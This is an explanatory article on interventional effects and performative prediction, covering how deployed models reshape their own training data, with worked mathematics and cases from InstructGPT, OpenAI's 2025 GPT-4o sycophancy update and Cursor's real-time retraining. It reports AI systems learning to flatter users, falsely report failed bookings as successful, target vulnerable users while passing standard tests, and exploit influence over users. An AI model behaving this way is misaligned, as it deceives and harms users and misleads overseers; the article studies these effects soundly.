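# Interventional effects: how deployed language models change the data they are later trained and judged on

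## What an interventional effect is

In machine learning, an interventional effect is a change in the data distribution caused by deploying a model. The data distribution is how often each kind of input, answer or rating occurs in the data that a model receives or learns from. For example, a chatbot answers questions, some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the answers, and the developer trains the next version on those clicks. Users can rate only the answers they see, so the ratings depend on what the old version wrote. When the changed data are used to train a later model, as they are here, the effect becomes a feedback loop.

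OpenAI opened such a route from users to training when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that guided the training of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes together had weakened the main signal that held flattery in check, and the user ratings had probably made the shift larger. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a comment reprinted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data.

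Two years earlier, *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from ByteDance Research, listed the interventional effect among the things that can make large language models untrustworthy. Its passage on the effect is short and written for readers who already know how developers train these models.

### How data enter a language model

Training runs in stages, each using a different kind of data. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions badly. When Liu and colleagues told one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to repeat "Show more love" ten times, it produced advice about repetitions of a physical exercise. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning,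 trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases that score on people's judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who helped build a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts with example answers and ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. They then trained InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's predictions as the reward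 signal.

OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, though they did none of this ranking. They wrote them mostly while trying out an earlier InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface. For the first version, Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write instructions, because customers seldom typed any into plain GPT-3. Once a model could follow instructions, customers gave it more of them, and these became training material for its successor.

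### What Liu and colleagues wrote

The survey sorts 29 risks under seven headings. The last, robustness, covers four: prompt attacks, paradigm and distribution shifts, the interventional effect, and poisoning attacks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of such lists, reproduces the same four in its entry *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026).

Liu and colleagues start from recommender systems and search engines, where researchers have long studied this kind of feedback, and write that it "possibly also exists" in language models because developers fine-tune models such as InstructGPT on human feedback. InstructGPT's ratings are an awkward example, and its prompts are a better one, because hired contractors did the ranking and would have continued however much the product pleased or annoyed its users.

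Suppose a language model serves some group of people poorly because its training data contain little about them. Members of the group use it less, so the developer collects even less data on them, and the next version may serve them worse still. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a similar process in a recommender system, with two groups of users who leave the platform if they receive no recommendation. The simulated system settled into a biased state although neither group was initially underrepresented. So departures can create a disparity as well as deepen one, at least if people leave as readily as they do in the simulation. The paper has no data on whether chatbot users do.

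In the other example, users keep approving a model's unethical outputs or disapproving of its rightful ones, and this feedback reinforces the pattern when it enters later pretraining or fine-tuning. This can happen even if no users leave or change their tastes, because the deployed model determines which answers they judge. A model that never produced the unethical answers would have collected no approval for them.

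Neither example comes with a measurement, and the survey's later tests do not provide one. Liu and colleagues ran experiments on eight of their 29 risks. To test robustness, they put 1,000 questions to six models with and without typos and checked whether the answers agreed. The tests on all eight risks question finished models, so they cannot detect an effect that works through what users do next and what a developer then trains on. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, but on data generated for their own safety test, not on data from users of a deployed model. A later theoretical paper, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), treats language model systems that keep updating themselves as a case where each update can alter the distribution of future training data.

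Liu and colleagues name three remedies. The first is to model how users will respond to a deployment, and the second is to train for long-term utility over many interactions. The third is to use methods from recommender research that remove feedback bias, including estimating how users would have reacted to other recommendations.

### Why "interventional"

An older form of the problem occurs in video ranking. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it, and the click seems to confirm the prediction. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the next step, in which the clicks become training data and the retrained system decides what people see next.

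The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, where to intervene on something is to set it from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. Choosing which model to deploy is such an intervention. The interventional effect is the difference between the data that come in after deployment and the data that another model would have drawn from the same people at the same time.

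*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a toy example in which one user likes drama and horror films and another likes drama and science fiction. A recommender offers both users a drama, both rate it highly, and it keeps offering them dramas. In its data, the two users will appear to have identical taste. A recommender that picked films at random would eventually offer both users science fiction, and their ratings would differ because only one of them likes it. The users are the same in both cases, so the difference in the data comes from the recommender.

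Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and call the function D the distribution map. There is an interventional effect if D(θ) and D(θ′) differ for two models θ and θ′. The notation comes from performative prediction, the theory of learning when a deployed model changes the data, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. David Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs.

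This comparison between models separates the interventional effect from ordinary change. In June 2023, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT who had scored the most points in NBA history. Its answer was Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, although LeBron James had passed him that February. The answer was out of date because of ordinary change, since James would have broken the record whichever chatbot had been released.

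Real data mix both kinds of change. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is the part that moves for outside reasons and α_t, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight. Suppose α_t is 0.9 for the questions that a chatbot receives. Nine-tenths of them would then arrive in the same proportions whichever version was running, and the start of a school term could swell the share of homework questions far more than any new release. Anyone who counted homework questions before and after a release in September would be measuring mostly the calendar. A sounder comparison runs two versions side by side on similar users.

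Poisoning also differs from an interventional effect because it does not require a model already in use. An attacker plants data to change what a model learns, for instance by buying web domains that a large training set draws on, or by adding crafted files to public code so that a programming assistant will suggest malicious code. The attacker needs only a developer who will collect the planted data. Deliberate distortion does count as an interventional effect when it is a response to a deployed model. For example, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who exaggerates symptoms to get the extra follow-up care that a hospital gives to patients its model labels "high-risk".

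### Where the change lands, and what would prove a loop

A deployed language model can change its data in three places. The first is who uses it and what they ask. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year before. Better models may have led to this change, but so may habit or word of mouth, and OpenAI offered no comparison to separate these causes. The second is users' ratings and behaviour, such as thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and whether they return the next day. The third is public text, since people post what models write and developers gather web pages for pretraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists generative modelling, predictive policing and recommendation among the fields where such feedback loops arise.

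A change in any of these places is only half of a loop. Showing a full loop requires evidence that the deployed model changed the data and that the changed data altered a later model. The first can happen without the second, as when a chatbot changes what students ask but its developer discards the logs. A developer may also train on data that the deployed model did not change, such as ratings that any competent chatbot would have received.

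InstructGPT nearly meets both demands. Ouyang and colleagues observed that instructions were rare on plain GPT-3, and they trained on the instructions that an early InstructGPT attracted. It hardly matters whether the same customers changed their habits or different customers arrived, because a change in who uses a model also changes its data. But nobody compared the two models side by side on similar customers, so part of the difference may be due to timing or the web interface.

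Ouyang and colleagues compared the later model, InstructGPT, with versions of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model 73.4 percent of the time, and preferred the other two versions to the same baseline 26.8 and 29.8 percent of the time. However, the public collections differed from the customer data in more than their prompts, and InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning. The test questions also came from customers of the same service, so the early model had probably influenced them as well as the training set.

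An interventional effect can be helpful or harmful. A collision warning that gets a driver to brake prevents the crash it predicted. Anyone who checked warnings against crashes would score that warning as a false alarm, but *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) sensibly counts a warning that turns a crash into a near-crash as a positive one. Sometimes people make predictions in order to change the outcome. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, cite school districts in the United States that predict which students may fail to graduate so that schools can help them.

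A model's predictions can distort its later training data even when they lead to good outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that flags patients likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. Staff follow up with the flagged patients, and many of them stay well. The records then show patients with risk factors who were not readmitted, and a model retrained on those records can underestimate the risk for similar patients, who may get no follow-up.

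## The mathematics of retraining on data the model has changed

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. They fit a new model to data collected while the old one was in use, deploy it, and later repeat the process. Much of the theory of performative prediction is about whether this process converges and, if it does, whether the resulting model is good.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on a data point z. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of data. If deployment changes the data, however, each model faces its own distribution D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that it induces:

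PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The model's parameters appear in both the loss and the data distribution of the performative risk, so the best model can be defined in two ways. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it induces itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

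### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss, the model receives a feature x, either +1 or −1, and forecasts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the forecast and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

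Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A developer who ignores feedback learns from tosses that no forecast has influenced and gets θ = 0.2. Deploying that model changes the coin's bias, and the best fit to the new tosses is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The next two rounds of retraining give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence converges to 0.25. This is the stable model, which solves θ = μ + εθ and so equals μ/(1 − ε).

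The expected squared error is PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². It is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | True chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the coin's odds exactly, but its risk is higher than that of the optimal model, which exaggerates them. Exaggerating the odds makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The optimal model's risk is 0.1833, of which 0.1789 comes from the coin's remaining randomness and 0.0044 from the model's own error. The stable model's risk is 0.1875, all of it from the coin's randomness.

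Retraining would lose this advantage. θ = 0.267 fits the optimal model's data better than the optimal model does, with a loss of 0.1789. But once the developer deploys it, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.186, which is higher than before retraining. This example does not show whether a learning system would pursue the gain from shifting its own data.

### When retraining settles

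Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart in their parameters, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work that would reshape one into the other.
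- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. The loss is bowl-shaped, and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of movement across the bowl.

Suppose two developers start with models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any given point. Since each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the minima of the two losses are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1 and one of the two is the stable model, the other approaches it. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distances from the stable model (0.05, 0.01, 0.002) shrink by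 exactly this factor each round.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Drivers who avoid a road when an app predicts a jam, and return when it does not, would behave roughly like this. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The distribution map jumps at 1/2, so it has no finite sensitivity ε.

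If the loss is not bowl-shaped, retraining may never settle, even when feedback is tiny. Suppose the loss is βyθ, a straight line in θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1. Let the outcome y equal ε times the deployed model's θ, with β and ε positive. If the deployed model has a positive θ, the line slopes upward and retraining picks −1. The outcome then turns negative, so the line slopes downward and the next round picks +1. Retraining keeps jumping between the two ends however small ε is, because with this loss a small change in the data can move the best θ from one end to the other.

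Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants using 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. The applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk under the current model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01, so retraining probably settles under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

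Retraining can converge on a poor model. Perdomo's group showed that a stable model and an optimal one can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found cases where this limit is too loose to help. In their example the outcome z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, which makes the performative risk (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ is between −1 and 1, the condition for convergence holds. Each retraining minimizes the loss on the latest data, which multiplies θ by 0.75, so a developer who starts at θ = 1 gets 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. But the risk is −0.25θ², so each retraining makes the deployed model worse, and the risk rises from −0.25 toward 0, the worst value available.

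This can happen in their example whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Below γ/(2β), and under a further condition on how the data respond to blends of two models, the performative risk is bowl-shaped and a developer can descend it directly, but doing so requires knowing how people would react to models not yet deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map and then optimizing against the estimate, which resembles Liu and colleagues' advice to model how users will respond.

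### Users who leave

Liu and colleagues worried that badly served people would use a model less and so disappear from its training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had already written this process as an equation. If N is the number of users in a group, then

N(next round) = N × ν(R) + new users

where R is the model's average loss on the group and ν(R), the retention rate, is the fraction who stay. Retention falls as the loss rises.

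In an invented example, a model has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to a minority it serves badly. Each round, 70 percent of the minority and 95 percent of the others stay, and nobody joins. After five rounds, 17 minority users and 696 others remain, so the minority's share has fallen from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent. If 10 minority users and 90 others join every round, the decline is slower, but the share still falls to 3.9 percent after five rounds and eventually settles at 1.8 percent.

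These figures hold retention fixed. In a full loop it would fall, because training minimizes average loss and a group with 2 percent of the data has 2 percent of the weight in that average. Hashimoto and colleagues show that even groups that start equal can become unequal. In one example, half the users have the value −1 and half have +1, the model offers everyone a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. Offering 0 gives both groups the same loss, and the model keeps offering 0 after retraining if the groups are exactly balanced. But if the retention rate is e^(−loss), a small imbalance grows by about 10 percent per round. The model ends up offering everyone one group's value, which is twice as far from the other group's value as 0 was.

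They also tested autocomplete systems built on small language models that predict each word from the previous one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English using one of ten systems, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used the stated retention rates in their equation. Training that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss raised retention for the African-American English tweets from 0.7 to 0.85. In the invented example without newcomers, that change would leave the minority at 6 percent after five rounds.

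This is evidence only that people who get bad service are more likely to say they would leave. The workers were typing assigned tweets, not necessarily in their own dialect, and no model was trained on data from the people who stayed. The alternative method can also amplify examples planted by an attacker, because those examples have high loss too.

### Strong feedback

The convergence theorem covers only models with limited influence on their data, but a popular recommender or chatbot may have a large influence. Moritz Hardt addresses this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026). He assumes that part of the outcome being predicted does not depend on the model. For a video platform that predicts watch time, this stable signal, f\*, might be the quality of each video. If f is the deployed model, the average outcome is a·f\* + b·f, where a is the strength of the signal and b is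 the strength of the feedback.

The developer retrains by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty δf², which discourages large predictions. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularization. For each video, the best prediction under this rule is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, which gives the update

f(next) = (a·f\* + b·f)/(1 + δ)

A fixed point is a model that the update leaves unchanged. Setting f(next) equal to f gives (1 + δ)f = a·f\* + b·f, so the fixed point is

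f = a·f\*/(1 + δ − b)

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by b/(1 + δ). The error therefore shrinks to zero if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. The absolute value is needed because b is negative when feedback is negative, such as when drivers avoid a road that an app recommends.

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is f\*. Retraining still converges to the signal even though the model's own influence is nine times as strong, but it converges slowly. After ten rounds, 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the initial error remains. A developer who retrained every three months would need two and a half years to complete those ten rounds.

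If b = 2, retraining without a penalty makes the predictions grow without limit. There is a stable model at −0.1·f\*, but it ranks the videos backwards, and retraining moves away from it. Retraining converges to 0.1·f\* with a penalty of δ = 2, and to about 0.033·f\* with δ = 4. Two videos with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 would then get predictions of 0.08 and 0.04 under the first penalty, or 0.027 and 0.013 under the second. These predictions have the right order and ratio, which is what Hardt means by recovering the signal's direction, but they are the wrong size because their size depends on the penalty the developer chose.

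Normalization rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment, so it also keeps only their direction. It works for positive feedback of any strength, unless the starting point is exactly opposite to the signal, but strong feedback makes it slow. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the guaranteed improvement is only 1 percent per round.

Hardt also shows how to recover the missing size. The coin follows the same update, with μx in place of a·f\* and ε in place of b. Its first three models were 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, so the changes between them were 0.04 and 0.008. The second change divided by the first is 0.2, which is ε. A developer can then calculate μ and the stable model without further retraining, and in this example the optimal model as well. The calculation fails if the world also changes for other reasons between rounds. If μ had risen to 0.21 before the last round, the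 third model would have been 0.258 and the same ratio would have given 0.45 for ε.

The ranking can also go wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose the signal contributes 0.10 to the better video and 0.08 to the worse one, but b is 0.5 for the better video and 0.7 for the worse. Without a penalty, the videos settle at 0.2 and 0.267, in the wrong order. A penalty of δ = 1 gives 0.067 and 0.062, which restores the correct order.

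### How well the theory fits language models

These results describe models that predict data, so the closest match in chatbot training is the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The results also assume that the loss is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which a neural network violates. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this assumption by working with predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is bowl-shaped in the prediction, however complex the network, and users react to a model's outputs rather than its parameters.

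Under their assumptions, retraining a neural network comes close to a stable model, though it may not reach one exactly. This result requires a stricter limit on how the data respond to the model. Their measure of distance between distributions, the χ² divergence, becomes infinite if one model attracts a kind of data that never occurs under another. Instructions were rare on plain GPT-3 but did occur, so the divergence for that shift would be finite, though perhaps too large for the guarantee to hold. The theorem would not cover a chatbot that led people to ask something nobody had asked its predecessor.

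The basic theory also ignores history. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is not true of Hashimoto's departing users, since the number who remain depends on every earlier model. An extension by Gavin Brown and colleagues lets the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. Stability then requires that the model fit the data and that the data have stopped changing. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. A developer who retrains sooner is fitting the model to people who are still adjusting. According to the survey, no known experiment has used a distribution map recorded from real deployments, so nobody has measured ε for a chatbot.

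Causes other than the model also shape the data, and they can help or hurt retraining. Lee and Zrnic show that if a share α of the data comes from these outside causes, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. When nine-tenths of the data have outside causes, the sensitivity ε can be ten times larger for the same bound. But the stable model also moves when the outside causes change. In their simulations of credit applicants, a large outside component helped retraining when it stayed constant and hurt when it changed at random each round.

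A developer also sees only some of the people its model affects. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users' behaviour confirms the app's predictions while everyone else's contradicts them. The more a model changes people's behaviour, the weaker the guarantee that what it learned from a sample holds for the population. Ratings from a chatbot's current users have the same limitation, since they come from people who chose to keep using it.

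Hardt's result, which he extends to mixtures of real and generated text, depends on a stable signal. That signal is easy to identify for the date of a battle but may be missing for a matter of opinion. Suppose users' ratings of answers to a disputed political question follow what the chatbot has told them. Then a = 0, and the update becomes f(next) = b·f/(1 + δ). If b is 1 and there is no penalty, the first version's opinion survives every retraining unchanged. Normalization also preserves it for any positive b. A large enough penalty makes the opinion fade to nothing, but it cannot recover what people would have thought without the chatbot, because their ratings no longer contain that information.

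Taste can be a stable signal even when no fact underlies it. For example, someone may enjoy horror films whichever recommender they use, though no fact makes horror films good. A stable signal may also be one the developer does not want. If people reliably prefer answers that flatter them, that preference is part of f\*, and retraining will converge on it as readily as on quality.

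## User feedback as training data

The deployed model writes answers, some users react to them, and the developer logs some of those reactions and turns them into a reward signal for a later model. The first distortion arises before any user reacts, in the selection of answers that users see.

### Which answers people see

Suppose a chatbot answers a common question 1,000 times, using style A for 900 answers and style B for 100. Users approve 450 of the A answers and 60 of the B answers. A developer who fine-tuned the next version on the approved answers would give it 450 examples of A and only 60 of B, even though users approved 50 percent of the A answers and 60 percent of the B answers. Dividing each approval count by the chance that the chatbot used that style gives 450/0.9 = 500 for A and 60/0.1 = 600 for B. These figures estimate how many approvals each style would have earned if the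 chatbot had used it all 1,000 times.

Comparing approval rates would have been enough here, but it can fail when some kinds of users are more likely than others to see a given style. Suppose that half of 1,000 users are generous and approve 70 percent of A answers and 80 percent of B answers. The other half are strict and approve 20 and 30 percent. The chatbot gives A to 90 percent of the generous users and B to 90 percent of the strict ones. A then has an approval rate of 65 percent and B only 35 percent, although both groups prefer B. If the developer divides each group's approvals by that group's chance of seeing the style, the totals are 450 for A and 550 for B, which correctly ranks B higher.

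Krauth and colleagues use a version of this weighting each time a recommender retrains. The recommender's previous estimate of people's tastes sets the chance of each recommendation, so its operator can calculate that chance and weight the ratings accordingly. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the weighting reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction tested. In another simulation, the weighting made different users' recommendations more alike, but so did training on randomly chosen items, so the feedback loop did not cause the similarity there.

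A language model also assigns a probability to whatever it writes, but for a long answer that probability is so small that dividing by it would let a few ratings outweigh all the others. A developer would have to group answers into styles, as in the example, and decide which differences matter. Even then, a single rating of a rare style could have too much weight. If B had appeared once in 1,000 answers, one approval would count as 1,000.

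Weighting cannot recover ratings for an answer that had no chance of appearing, because that would require dividing by zero. For recommenders that never offer a person the same item twice, Krauth and colleagues avoid this problem by using ratings from rounds when the item was still available. Their approach requires that the item had a chance of appearing in some round and that the person would have rated it the same way in any round. If months of seeing style A have taught people to like it, the weighted log will reflect only their new taste. Weighting also cannot correct for the loss of users, like those who leave in Hashimoto and colleagues' retention equation, because it only rebalances the answers among the people who remain.

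### Who responds, and what the developer logs

Users choose whether to react to the answers that the developer's system selects. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, that 2 percent of the satisfied users click thumbs-up, and that 6 percent of the others click thumbs-down. The log will contain 16 approvals and 12 disapprovals, an approval rate of 57 percent, even though 80 percent of users are satisfied. If a new version made half of those 12 critics give up without clicking, the approval rate would rise to 73 percent without any user being more satisfied.

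Developers can log what people do with an answer instead of relying on clicks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. But acceptance can also mislead. GitHub originally optimized its programming assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on that rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters programmers kept.

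### When training rewards changing the users

A model can score better by predicting people more accurately or by making them easier to predict. The performatively optimal forecaster of the biased coin scored better by making the coin easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning algorithm would learn to do this. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

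In their supervised unit test, a model predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. A model that keeps predicting 0 for the first number and slightly over 0.5 for the second has an average loss of 0 on the first and about 1.25 on the second, which is more than a third lower in total.

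Ordinary gradient descent did not find this shortcut, so the incentive to take it stayed hidden. Gradient descent reduces the error at the current step, when the previous prediction has already determined how random the first number is. Raising the second prediction therefore only adds error, and training pushes it back toward 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to have predicted more than 0.5 a moment earlier now had a lower loss, so the procedure tended to copy it. Large populations often failed the test even though the loss function hadn't changed, because selection between learners revealed an incentive that training within each learner had hidden.

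This can happen without a population. In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with instructions to maximize only the current reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on the long-term strategy of cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the high rewards from its earlier cooperation.

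To address this, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive benefits instead, so the first gains no advantage when the training procedure selects which learners to copy. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in some small populations.

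Context swapping failed in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often they returned depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the simulation started with identical users but drifted apart. Krueger and colleagues think that the best recommendations then differed between copies, so swapping kept moving learners to users they had not been fitted to. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations changed users, the experiment is evidence about the algorithms and not about news readers.

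A chatbot developer who tests several candidate models on users and releases the one that scores best is also selecting between learners. If the test lasts long enough for a candidate to change its users, the winner may be the one that changed its users in the ways that most raised its score.

### Simulated users with exploitable ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, the researchers trained Llama to give more answers like those that had earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that had earned a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

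The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. When all the simulated users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the travel conversations, for example, the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

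For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic mix in which only 2 percent of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful habits and gave the rest appropriate advice. It also targeted vulnerable users when the notes did not call anyone gullible. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model scored about the same as before training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

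Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about whether bookings were complete and instead talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

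The experiment simulated a whole feedback loop, in which each version's conversations trained the next. It involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues call their risky-advice setup unrealistic. The models were also small by later standards. The result about the 2 percent matters most for real chatbots, because it requires only a few people who are easy to manipulate and a model that can identify them.

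### The GPT-4o update

Ratings from real users influenced both the training and the release of OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users. The ratings contributed to the reward in training. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the existing version. Those users seemed to like the new model.

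Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and it decided to trust the users' reactions. Two days after completing the release, it concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It then withdrew the release, which took about a day.

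The case is evidence for the second half of a loop, in which user data change a later model. That evidence is limited because it comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, which found that several changes contributed to the flattery, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. Evidence for the first half, in which the deployed model changes the user data, would have to show that the ratings depended on which model OpenAI had deployed. People who like agreement might have rewarded it in any chatbot. OpenAI does not report training any later model on ratings of the flattering version.

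In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles Liu and colleagues' advice to train for long-term utility, and it could help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But later satisfaction also depends on how the chatbot has changed the user. When Krueger and colleagues tuned their short-sighted agent with a second reinforcement learning procedure, the agent began to exploit its influence on later steps only if that procedure rewarded more than one step. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, a result they attributed to unstable training.

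### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has since shortened the time between feedback and retraining to hours. It first trained Tab this way and then extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being updated.

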